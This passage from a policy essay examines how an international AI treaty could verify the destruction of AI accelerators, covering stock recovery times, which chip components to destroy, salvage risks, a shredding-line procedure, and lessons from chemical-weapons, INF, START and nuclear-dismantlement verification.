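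If the world destroyed half its accelerators, the stock would return to its size nine months earlier. It would take less than nine months to recover, however, because factories now produce twice as much as they did then. If production kept growing along the same path, the time to regain the original stock would be:

t = D × log₂(1 + d)

Here D is the doubling time and d is the share destroyed. If half the stock is destroyed, t is 5.3 months. The illustrative figures below assume steady growth.

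| Share destroyed | Stock falls to its level of | Time to regain the original stock | Shortfall after 18 months, compared with no destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months earlier | 1.2 months | 2.5% |
| 50% | 9 months earlier | 5.3 months | 12.5% |
| 90% | 30 months earlier | 8.3 months | 22.5% |
| 100% | none left | 9 months | 25% |

Even if the world destroyed every accelerator, it could have as much computing capacity as before within nine months. Production may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But even if production stayed at today's level, the world would replace half the destroyed stock in six and a half months.

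Cutting production makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the world destroys half its accelerators and cuts production to a tenth of today's level, and each accelerator lasts five years. The stock would peak at about 70 percent of its original size after a little over three years, then fall to about 46 percent as the older accelerators wore out.

These figures are for the whole world, and the two countries wouldn't recover at the same speed. American companies can buy from the world's largest chipmakers, while China has far less access to advanced memory. If both destroyed half their stock and production continued without limits, the US would probably rebuild first. China might therefore insist on production limits, even though both countries would destroy the same share.

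Krueger would dismantle the factories as well as the chips. He argues this is practical because production depends on a few companies, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes TSMC's most advanced lithography machines. He warns that the plan becomes less effective as the technology spreads. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain. They chose a more permissive treaty partly because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

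### Destroying now or threatening to destroy later

Kokotajlo's more recent proposal, described in the 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is that computing capacity built after an agreement should be destroyed if the agreement breaks down. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new accelerators. Alternatively, the two could build their new data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory.

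Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) questions whether either side would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, could here deter a country from enforcing the deal, because if China destroyed America's data centers, America would destroy China's. China would also fall further behind. In the AI 2040 scenario, it has a bit more than half as much computing capacity as the US by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost their new data centers and fell back on the accelerators they had kept in storage. Forethought adds that a violator might secretly disable the kill switches beforehand, and that a delay of even a few days could be fatal.

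Destroying accelerators at the start avoids this problem, since neither side has to trust the other to act in a crisis. But both sides lose the accelerators immediately, even if the agreement would have held anyway.

### Which parts to ruin

An H100 module has four main layers. The top layer holds the compute die, an 814-square-millimeter (approximately) piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each roughly a centimeter across. They sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon containing the fine wiring that connects them. The interposer sits on a package substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. The board supplies power and links the module to the rest of the server.

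Breaking the board stops the accelerator from working, but a repair shop could move the whole package to another board. Cracking the interposer is harder to undo because its wiring is too fine to repair by hand. But the compute die and memory stacks might survive, and a factory could try to remove and repackage them. To prevent any reuse, the host has to ruin the compute die and every memory stack. Other designs have more pieces. NVIDIA's B200 has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and AMD's MI300X divides its computing among eight small dies.

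Destroying an accelerator's memory matters as much as destroying its processor. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, not compute dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. If a host drilled only through the compute dies of 100,000 H100s, it would keep 500,000 memory stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the host would have enough for 62,500 similar processors. By Epoch AI's conversion, these would equal about 48,000 H100s, almost half the number supposedly destroyed. This is an upper limit. Some stacks would break during removal, and Huawei would need to redesign the processor, because the 910C uses an older type of memory.

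The circuit boards matter less, but the host shouldn't keep them either, because it could use them to repair registered accelerators that have working dies but failed boards.

### Salvage from discarded boards

People already recover chips from discarded electronics on a large scale. In 2012, a US Senate committee described how workers in China removed chips from electronic waste, cleaned them and relabeled them as new. It found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the US military supply chain, involving more than a million parts.

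Workshops have done similar work with processors that can run AI. In late 2023, hardware news sites reported that Chinese factories were taking the processors and memory from NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards and putting them on new boards better suited to servers. Other workshops doubled the cards' memory. Repair technicians elsewhere later opened broken 4090s and found that someone had removed the processor and memory.

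These jobs are easier than salvaging an H100's memory, because a 4090's memory chips are soldered directly to its circuit board. But repairs to data center accelerators are also common. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialized in repairing NVIDIA accelerators, mainly H100s and A100s. One of them handled up to 500 a month.

In the best-known case involving high-bandwidth memory, SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that suppliers had attached memory stacks to cheap processors with weak, low-temperature solder so that buyers in China could detach the memory and use it elsewhere. In an ordinary H100, by contrast, hardened resin surrounds the tiny solder joints, and pulling on a stack could crack it. There is no well-documented case of anyone recovering working memory stacks from ordinary accelerators in large numbers, but the parts are so scarce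 that inspectors shouldn't count on recovery remaining difficult.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Can the host undo it? | Can an inspector see that it worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the firmware | Yes, with new or altered firmware | No; a locked accelerator looks the same as a working one |
| Blowing a fuse on the board | Yes, with a soldering iron | Yes, but the dies are unharmed |
| Blowing fuses inside the chip | Not directly, but the host may find a way around them | Only by testing, which is weak evidence |
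| Drilling | No, for any die with a large hole through it | Yes, if the inspector can see every die |
| Crushing | No, for shattered dies; some may survive | Partly; resin can hide an intact memory stack |
| Shredding and screening | No, if every piece is small enough | Yes, from the size of the pieces |
| Melting in a smelter | No | Yes, but the remains don't show what went in |

Firmware is the low-level software that starts an accelerator and controls it. A manufacturer can write a version that stops the accelerator from computing, but it can also write another that removes the restriction. In 2021, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the cryptocurrency-mining limit on its RTX 3060 cards. Under a treaty, a government could secretly order its own chipmaker to remove the restriction on its accelerators.

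Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger lock for future chips. Thousands of small security circuits spread through each chip would block essential functions unless they had recently received authorization. To get around the lock, a host would have to defeat a great many of these circuits. Keeping the chip offline wouldn't help, because it would stop working without new authorization. But the design can't help with accelerators that already exist, and it doesn't disable chips irreversibly, since a locked chip that can receive authorization could be made to work again.

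**Fuses.** Chips contain microscopic fuses that manufacturers blow to record settings permanently or turn off faulty sections. Blown fuses are extremely hard to restore, but they often only store a value that another part of the chip has to read and act on. Microsoft used such fuses in the Xbox 360 to stop owners from installing older software. In 2011, hackers got around the console's security by sending its processor a precisely timed electrical pulse, which made it treat a failed check as passed. A fuse that physically cut the chip's main power would be better, but existing accelerators may not have one.

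Testing can show that an accelerator works, if it multiplies matrices correctly, but can't show that it has been permanently disabled. An accelerator that doesn't respond might still work once it receives a secret command.

**Drilling and crushing.** A technician can remove the heat sink and drill through the compute die and each memory stack in view of the inspector. An H100 has one compute die and five memory stacks, so it needs at least six holes, and 100,000 H100s need at least 600,000. The holes should be several millimeters wide because the chip can work without some of its parts. NVIDIA sells the H100 with only 132 of its 144 computing units turned on, though a hole also cuts power and signal wiring. Crushing is faster because one press can hit the die and all the memory stacks at once, but the board can bend or snap while a memory stack survives.

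**Shredding and melting.** A coarse shredder might tear a board into pieces five centimeters wide and leave whole dies in some of them. A strip shredder might let a thin die slip through edge-on. The host can avoid both problems by passing the shredded pieces through a screen with 5-millimeter square holes and reshredding any that don't fit. A memory stack a centimeter wide can't pass through those holes at any angle.

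Melting destroys a chip only if the temperature is high enough. Common lead-free solder melts at about 220 degrees Celsius, and technicians remove working chips from boards at temperatures only slightly higher. A copper smelter runs at well over 1,000 degrees, which melts the chip's wiring and destroys its circuits. Smelting also recovers copper and gold, so it is a sensible last step for shredded boards. Inspectors must identify individual accelerators before the boards are shredded, because they can't do so afterwards.

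Drilling and shredding work well together. Drilling at the data center would make the accelerators useless before anyone could divert them on the way to a shredder, and shredding would destroy any part the drill had missed.

### Why data-destruction standards are not enough

Governments already have detailed rules for destroying storage devices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest revision of its guidelines, SP 800-88, in September 2025. The guidelines describe three levels of treatment. Clearing protects data from ordinary recovery methods, purging protects it from advanced laboratory methods, and destroying also leaves the device unable to store data. For technical details, the revision refers to other standards, including IEEE 2883 and the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA requires agencies to reduce solid-state storage that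 held classified information to particles about 2 millimeters across.

Equipment for destroying storage media would be useful for accelerators, but the rules for sanitizing media are designed to protect data. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents soon after it loses power, so the 2014 revision of NIST's media sanitization guidelines let owners purge this kind of memory just by disconnecting it from power. An H100 stored in a warehouse could therefore meet the data standard and still be able to train a model.

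The data standards can require smaller fragments than a treaty needs. A sliver of a storage chip may still hold readable data, which is one reason IEEE 2883 dropped ordinary shredding from its accepted methods, but a sliver of a compute die can't compute anything. Shredding to the NSA's 2-millimeter limit would break an H100's compute die into about 200 pieces. A 5-millimeter limit would already leave nothing worth salvaging, and would let the same machines destroy more accelerators each day. Any storage drives or chips that held secrets could go through a finer shredder separately.

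A company that shreds its old drives wants the data gone, so it has little reason to cheat, and an auditor can often rely on its records. But a host destroying accelerators under a treaty may want to keep them. An ordinary recycling certificate, which the recycler issues to its own paying customer, would therefore give a rival state little assurance.

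## Witnessing destruction in large numbers

The MIRI draft would replace the recycler's certificate with one that inspectors help to produce. Article V, paragraph 7 keeps broken and surplus accelerators on the register until their destruction is certified. It also bars a state from destroying any accelerator without oversight. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without express permission. Scher and colleagues say only that "the details will need to be explained in an Annex", which they have not written.

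Even when the aim is to have fewer accelerators, there is reason to forbid a state from destroying its own without inspectors present. Otherwise, it could explain any missing accelerator by saying it had already shredded it. Iraq created this kind of doubt in 1991, when it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons. It could never fully prove what it had destroyed, and the uncertainty lasted until the invasion of 2003.

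### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how detailed such an annex can be. *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, a part of the convention's Verification Annex, defines destruction by its result. The state must convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for weapons, and make the munitions permanently unusable. It may choose any method except dumping the weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. An annex for accelerators could likewise set a maximum size for the fragments and let the host choose the machine.

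Each state first declared how much of each chemical it had, where it was stored, and how many munitions of each type held it. From then on, nothing could leave a storage site except to be destroyed. The state could maintain the weapons but not replace their contents or casings. Inspectors checked the declarations on site and used seals and tags to track the stock.

Every destruction plant also had its own inspection plan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, had to send the state a draft at least 270 days before destruction began. Its staff visited the plant at least 240 days before the start and had access for at least the last 60 days to install and test their instruments.

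That timetable would be too slow for accelerators, because the world's stock would roughly double in 270 days at its recent rate of growth. The convention had a faster route for plants that operated during its first 390 days, under temporary arrangements that its executive council had to approve within 60 days. An accelerator annex could save more time by including a standard design for a shredding line, because one is far simpler than a plant that destroys nerve agent.

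Inspectors could stay at the plant throughout destruction. The state notified them at least four hours before each shipment left storage, and they checked its contents before destruction. They could watch the process, have samples taken, and examine the end product and the mutilated metal parts. They could use the plant's operating data if they could authenticate it. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirmed the state's declaration of how much it had destroyed.

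The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon on July 7, 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). A US government editorial published by VOA described this as the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

Destroying chemical weapons took much longer than planned. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. States could get extensions, but only until April 2012, 15 years after the convention took effect. The United States finished more than 11 years after that deadline, although it met a later commitment to finish by September 30, 2023, as Israel National News reported.

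The delay didn't deceive anyone, because inspectors knew how much was left. But a similar delay would defeat the purpose of destroying accelerators, which would be obsolete long before it ended. A host that went slowly could even benefit, because it could use its boards for most of their useful lives and shred them when it would have replaced them anyway. An annex could prevent this by making the host switch off all the boards on the destruction list at the start and barring it from installing new ones whenever it fell behind schedule.

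The convention's small first target is worth copying because it let states test the procedures before they gave up much. For a host with a million accelerators, the first 1 percent would be 10,000 boards, which the shredding line described below could destroy in just over two days.

The 72,304 tonnes include only what states declared. The Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* reports that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. Syria shows how serious such a gap can be. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that these had all been destroyed. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

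An OPCW team had been examining Syria's declaration since 2014 and kept finding gaps and inconsistencies. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond the declared ones might have been involved in the program. The destruction of the 1,300 tonnes was real, but the inspectors' records of it were no evidence about anything Syria had left out. A complete set of certificates for 100,000 accelerators would likewise be no evidence about undeclared ones.

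### Missiles and bombers

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a closer precedent for accelerators in one respect, because its inspectors counted solid objects one at a time. Within three years of the treaty taking effect, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The two countries brought them from about 160 sites to a few elimination facilities (Richter, *Implementing the INF-Treaty*). Roland Lajoie, who led the US On-Site Inspection Agency, put the Soviet total at about 6,000 items, counting launchers, canisters and other equipment as well as missiles (*The INF Treaty*).

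Under the INF Treaty, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could destroy a listed item unless the other's inspectors were there to record it, and each gave the other 30 days' notice before beginning. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, reports that 129 American teams traveled to the Soviet Union to record the destruction.

The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* specifies what inspectors were to see. Immediately before destruction began, an inspector recorded the type and number of items, looking inside the launch canisters if necessary. If the host was going to burn a rocket stage, an inspector watched it continuously from that check until the fire was out. The host had to cut launchers in two at places "that are not assembly joints", since it could easily reassemble a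 launcher taken apart at its joints. Unplugging an accelerator's board or desoldering its memory would be the equivalent of cutting a launcher at a joint. After the missile items were destroyed, both sides confirmed the result in writing.

The protocol also covered accidents. If a missile was lost or wrecked, its owner had 48 hours to report what had happened and where, and the other side could inspect the spot. An accelerator annex would need a similar rule for fires and floods, and the boards would have to stay on the register until inspectors had seen the remains.

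Copying the INF model in full would be a serious mistake for accelerators, because the two countries destroyed the missiles but kept the most dangerous components. The protocol let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance parts before destroying a missile, and Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling warheads. A host that did the same with accelerators would shred the circuit boards and keep the compute dies and memory, so the MIRI draft's ban on salvage is essential.

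The treaty also left out allies' missiles. West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had missiles of the same types and destroyed them between 1991 and 2002 without INF inspections. An accelerator agreement that covered only hardware inside the US and China would similarly leave out boards that US and Chinese companies keep in other countries.

Because the Soviet Union started with many more missiles, the treaty capped what each side could have left at each stage, rather than requiring both to destroy the same number. By the 29th month, for example, neither could keep enough deployed intermediate-range launchers to carry more than 171 warheads. Negotiators would face the same problem with accelerators, because the US has far more than China, and China would run out first if each country shredded 100,000 boards a month.

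Inspectors sometimes saw things that didn't match the declarations. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise-missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's official photographs. An American escort recalled that they asked logical questions and accused nobody. Inspectors could record such ambiguities in their reports, but only governments could judge whether the other side had complied. The same division of labor would suit a shredding line, because inspectors there will see many oddities, most of them innocent.

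The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) relied more on what satellites could see. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, a missile silo counted as holding a missile until its owner had removed or destroyed the door and either dug the silo out to a depth of eight meters or blown it up to a depth of six. The hole then had to stay visible for 90 days. According to the official *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the treaty set no detailed procedures for destroying the missiles from those silos because it did not limit how many a country could store. Destroying the silos was enough, since a missile of that kind is little use without one. Accelerators have no equivalent of the silo. Satellites could show a host demolishing a data center, but the boards would work just as well in another building.

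A bomber no longer counted toward the limit once the host had cut off its tail, again away from any joint. The host then removed the wings, cut the rest of the fuselage in two, and left the wreckage in the open for up to 90 days. Workers at Davis-Monthan used a 13,000-pound steel guillotine on the first of 350 old B-52s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A later treaty, New START, gave the US credit for destroying aircraft that it no longer used. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 39 retired B-52Gs still counted as deployed bombers in 2011, and would until the Air Force cut off their tails. The Air Force eventually did this to all 39, according to the magazine's *Last B-52G Falls to New START*.

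Under the MIRI draft's rule on broken accelerators, destroying a broken one would lower the official total as much as destroying a working one. If 5 percent of a host's accelerators are broken and it has to destroy 10 percent, it can meet half of the requirement without losing any working ones. An annex could count only accelerators that pass a performance test toward the required cut, and still require the host to shred the broken ones.

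The US kept another 41 B-52s but converted them to carry only conventional weapons. New START expired in February 2026, and Nautilus Institute's *After New START* describes a US law that allows the government to start returning converted bombers to a nuclear role. The 39 B-52s whose tails were removed will not return to service.

### A procedure for accelerators

Suppose a host has to destroy 100,000 H100s, and the two sides have set up a shredding line beside the data center. The line takes one board every 20 seconds.

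The work starts with intake. Inspectors choose which racks the host empties each day, so that the host can't prepare a batch of fakes in advance. They scan each board's serial number and compare it with the register. A host that wanted to cheat would probably hand over a replica or an older board in place of a good one. The signs would be a number that isn't on the register, a number already marked as destroyed, or a board that doesn't match its baseline fingerprint. Honest mistakes will look similar. If one record in a thousand is wrong, inspectors will find about four problem boards a day. They can put these in a sealed container for both sides to examine later, without stopping the line.

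The performance test comes next and is easiest to run while the boards are still in their servers. To keep up with the shredder, inspectors would have to test about 540 servers a day. If each test took half an hour, including setup, they could test every board, rather than a sample, by running 12 servers at a time. All eight boards in a server should run the test at once, with the server disconnected from its network. If one board is a fake and the other seven share its work, the test will take at least 14 percent longer, so inspectors need to know the normal time to within a few percent. Boards that fail go to a separate line, where an X-ray can show whether they are broken accelerators or empty shells.

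After the test, technicians pull the boards out and take them to the shredder. This is the best moment for a swap, because the board has just passed every check. The INF rule of continuous observation should apply here, and it is much easier to follow if the shredder is close by and few boards are waiting. A host that stole an hour's supply of 180 boards from the queue would need more than five months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would need only a week if it stole a full day's supply of 4,320 from a storeroom overnight.

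A gap in the video, a damaged seal, or a change in the weight of a tray of boards would be a sign of a swap. Inspectors should then treat every board in the queue as unchecked and compare it with its fingerprint again. Drilling through the chips straight after the test would make a swap less worthwhile, and an X-ray at the mouth of the shredder would let inspectors check the compute die and all five memory stacks one last time.

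The shredder could have a hidden exit. Before the first run, inspectors should look inside it, as OPCW inspectors do in their final engineering review of a destruction plant, and should put a known number of marked dummy boards through it. Once the shredder is in regular use, the riskiest time is a jam, when mechanics open the machine and pull boards out by hand. Nobody should open it unless an inspector is watching, and every board that comes out has to go back in.

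Inspectors can then pass the debris through a screen to check that no piece is too large, and weigh it to check that none is missing. If a bare board weighs one kilogram, a day's debris should weigh 4,320 kilograms. A scale accurate to 0.1 percent could be wrong by about four boards a day, or 100 over the whole job, so weighing is a useful check on the count but can't replace it.

Chemical analysis of the debris would add little. An inspector at a chemical-weapons plant can test a sample for traces of nerve agent, but an H100's processor and memory contain only a few grams of silicon, and the glass fibers in the circuit board contain silicon too. Inspectors can confirm from the debris that the host shredded about the right weight of electronics into small enough pieces, but evidence that the electronics were working accelerators has to come from the earlier steps.

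It would still be sensible to keep the debris under seal for 90 days, the period START used for bombers and silos, in case a question came up. The remains of 100,000 boards would fit in a few shipping containers.

The destruction certificate could cover the 180 boards shredded in one hour. For each board it would list the model, the serial number, the fingerprint record, the test result and the time it went into the shredder. For the whole batch it would give the weight of the debris, the number of the container that holds it, and anything unusual the inspectors saw. Both sides would sign it. A tired or dishonest clerk might copy the intake list instead of recording what went into the shredder. The weight of the debris would reveal this if it were too low for the number of boards listed, such as 170 kilograms for 180 boards.

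Finally, the inspectors reconcile the certificates with the register. The number of boards that should be left is:

remaining = opening stock + arrivals − departures − certified destroyed

If a host starts with 100,000 accelerators, receives 2,000 more, sends none away and destroys 50,000, it should have 52,000. If inspectors count only 51,940, double-counted deliveries or misread serial numbers might explain the 60 missing accelerators. On their own, those 60 would need about 16 months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors have time to look for an innocent explanation. They should still look after each week's work, before small discrepancies add up.

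The certificates stay useful after the shredding ends. If a board later turns up in a repair shop or another data center, and its serial number and fingerprint match those of a board certified as destroyed, somebody has cheated.

### How long it would take

A line that destroys one board every 20 seconds can destroy 4,320 boards a day if it never stops. The table below shows how long a job would take with the line running nonstop and with more realistic hours.

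| Boards | Lines | Hours per day | Share of that time running | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 24 | 100% | 23 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 24 | 80% | 29 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 8 | 80% | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 24 | 100% | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 24 | 80% | 29 |

INF inspectors never worked nearly this fast. The US Air Force sawed its ground-launched cruise missiles in half around the clock, usually over a weekend, and then the Soviet inspectors went home until the next batch. According to the official history, the Air Force destroyed about 40 missiles and launchers per session, or one every 72 minutes over 48 hours.

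Suppose each accelerator line needs six inspectors at a time: one at intake, two at the test servers, one at the shredder, one with the debris and one keeping the records. Three eight-hour shifts would take 18 people a day, which requires a staff of about 25 if each works five days a week. Ten lines would need about 250. The INF treaty allowed each side only 200 approved inspectors, plus a separate list for the continuous monitoring of missile plants, and each side could send no more than 20 to an elimination.

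The inspectors may be less reliable than the machines. An inspector at the shredder would see 1,440 nearly identical boards in a shift, and few people can pay close attention for that long. Automatic counters and cameras would have to do most of the monitoring. The inspectors could rotate between posts every hour or so, and either side could add marked dummy boards to test whether inspectors notice them.

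### How accelerators differ from munitions

Accelerators are small and valuable, so inspectors would have to worry about thieves as well as the host government. At the original price of around $25,000 a board, one destruction line would destroy about $108 million of hardware a day. An employee who smuggled out a single H100 could sell it for a lot of money. Few people would want to steal leaking sarin rockets from the American chemical stockpile, which the VOA editorial called "obsolete". If a board went missing, inspectors might not be able to tell whether the government had ordered the theft.

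Shredding accelerators would expose fewer secrets than monitoring working ones, because there would be no models or customer data left to protect, but it could still reveal the chips' designs, which are also commercial secrets. A five-millimeter fragment of a compute die can contain about two billion intact transistors, which a rival's laboratory could study under a microscope, and an X-ray of a whole board shows how its parts fit together. Inspectors should therefore examine the debris on site and not take any of it away. For photographs, they could follow the INF treaty, under which only the host's escorts operated the cameras and each side got a copy of every picture.

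The biggest difference is that companies are still making accelerators. The INF treaty banned the production of the missiles it covered, and about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk to check what came out. The plant still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, which closely resembled the banned SS-20. Lajoie described plans to X-ray every missile railcar that left, in case one missile was hidden inside another. Under the MIRI draft, accelerator production would stop wherever inspectors couldn't track the new chips from the factory.

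Without a limit on production, even a large destruction program might not reduce the total. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents and the number doubles every nine months, factories are adding roughly 51,000 a day. Ten shredding lines that destroyed only H100s would remove 43,200 a day, so the stock would keep growing. A hundred lines would destroy chips much faster than factories add them, but would need about 2,500 inspectors. If governments cut production to a tenth of its current level, ten lines would shrink the stock by about 38,000 a day.

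## What rehearsals of nuclear disarmament inspections found

An inspector at a shredding line can switch on an accelerator, X-ray it and watch it go into the machine. Inspectors confirming that a foreign state has dismantled a nuclear warhead can't examine it that closely, because knowing the size, shape and materials of its parts would help them design weapons of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an obstacle if the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, because it forbids nuclear-armed states to help such countries build them and forbids those countries to seek the help.

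According to *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023), no arms control agreement had covered nuclear warheads by 2023. Most limited the missiles and bombers that carry them. New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles, but it didn't limit stored warheads or require either side to disclose anything about them. In 2020, the US and Russia briefly discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads, but Russia called the inspections the US wanted "unacceptable".

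Most evidence about verifying warhead dismantlement comes from exercises, usually within one country or between friendly ones. Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, worked together in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, but their scientists measured each other's nuclear tests and did not observe warheads being dismantled.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors would rely mainly on a chain of custody. They would seal the warhead's container where the host stores it and check the seal again at the dismantlement site. They would search the dismantlement room for hidden nuclear material before the work began. The host's technicians would then take the warhead apart in private, while inspectors checked everything that went in or out. The plutonium core would go into a sealed container in a monitored store, and the inspectors would search the empty room again.

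A record with no gaps shows that the core in the store came from the object the inspectors sealed at the beginning, but not that this object was a warhead. Specialists call this the initialization problem and have two main ways of dealing with it.

Inspectors can test whether a warhead is genuine by checking its attributes, which are properties that both sides agree a warhead should have, such as containing plutonium or more than a certain mass of it. This reveals little about the warhead, but a fake containing a suitable piece of plutonium would pass. Inspectors can also match a template, by recording the radiation pattern of a warhead they believe is genuine and comparing other warheads of the same type with it. A whole pattern is harder to fake than a few properties, but if the host supplies a fake as the reference, every copy of that fake will match. Inspectors could reduce this risk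 by choosing the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles, where a host is unlikely to keep fakes.

Either measurement would record secrets, so the instrument has to sit behind an information barrier, which processes the data and shows only a yes or a no. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes that Britain and Norway built. A detector measures the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container, and software compares them with those of the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means there is none or not enough. The device then deletes the data.

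The host worries that such a device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever it measures. Britain and Norway designed theirs together from ordinary commercial components so that both could understand it. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

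### Real weapons and fakes

In the 1960s the US offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Each country would obtain the uranium by dismantling weapons under inspection. To learn how convincing this process would be and how many secrets it would expose, the US tested it on its own weapons. *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1969) describes this test, Field Test FT-34, which ran from June to October 1967 at four weapons plants and took 43 person-years of work.

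The 26 main inspectors had ten days of training, and nearly all were serving officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They examined 40 real weapons of five types, all due for retirement, and 32 fakes of four types. The fakes contained nuclear material, and the organizers designed them to fail at different levels of scrutiny. One was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose, and a Geiger counter should have shown that the plutonium was in the wrong place. Another was a modified training warhead from an air-defense missile, which the organizers expected to fool everyone. The inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to think it was fake.

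| What inspectors could do | Real weapons judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | All judged correctly | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 49% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma detectors | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| Also study X-rays | 95% | 62% | 81% | 112 |

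Each batch contained ten real weapons and eight fakes, so an inspector who called everything real would have been right 56 percent of the time. Inspectors who saw only the outside did worse, catching almost none of the fakes and rejecting 15 percent of the real weapons, partly by guessing. X-rays helped, but inspectors who had them still accepted more than a third of the fakes, and no team judged a whole batch correctly.

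The last column overstates how much the leakage grew, because it counts some secrets more than once when inspectors could learn them in several ways. Inspectors could learn 33 distinct secrets at the lowest level of access and 60 at the highest, but the additional secrets were much more valuable. After the test, weapons experts scored what a foreign country could gain from each level. The average score was about 9 for an outside examination, 27 for everything short of X-rays, and 97 with X-rays included.

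The experts also gave 445 points to full access to the dismantling, which nobody had tried in the field. In a separate exercise on paper, specialists from the weapons laboratories identified every weapon correctly when given the information that full access would provide. Even then, some specialists were only 99 percent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force.

Officials disagreed about how sensitive the Geiger counter readings were. The readings can reveal where nuclear material is inside a weapon, which the experts thought was the least useful thing for a foreign country to learn. But *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo by staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons, describes what the readings revealed as "extremely sensitive". The staff also saw no way to be certain that a weapon was real "short of firing the devices".

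Many of the leaks came from the weapons' surroundings. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers, which counted as unclassified when no weapon was nearby. They could calculate the frequency of a bomb's radar by measuring its antenna. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed another secret. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built facility with general-purpose tools could reduce the number of items exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one. The same facility would still expose 59 items if X-rays were used.

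### Cheating in the host's laboratory

FT-34 also tested whether inspectors could trust measurements of the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. Laboratory staff secretly altered instruments and swapped materials in 187 of 504 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven. They caught most of those because of faulty equipment or careless staff. In one case, a technician who didn't know about the deception mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of an instrument the night before. A team of three professional laboratory scientists then faced 12 altered operations and caught none.

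Seven out of 187 is about 4 percent. If each attempt independently carried that risk, a host would have an even chance of being caught within 18 attempts, which might be enough to deter it. But the staff improved with practice, so a well-prepared host would probably face a lower risk. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory.

The inspectors also had trouble with weighing. They compared the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of everything that came out of it, and the two totals differed by 0.4 to 800 pounds. The largest difference was only about 3 percent of the weight of a batch, but it equaled 93 percent of the weight of all the nuclear material recovered from a batch. Some scales were unreliable, the plants kept records in different ways, and inspectors made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds.

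### A helpful host and a difficult one

Britain and Norway held their first exercise in 2008 and a longer one in 2009, both in Norway. They reversed their real roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had invited inspectors, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. Torland was dismantling a bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

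The dismantling took several days in 2009. The inspectors marked each seal with glitter set in glue, which formed a random pattern. Torland's staff then searched the rooms with gamma and neutron detectors and applied the seals while the inspectors supervised. The inspectors later compared photographs of each pattern by flicking between them on a screen. The information barrier checked the container at four points and showed green each time.

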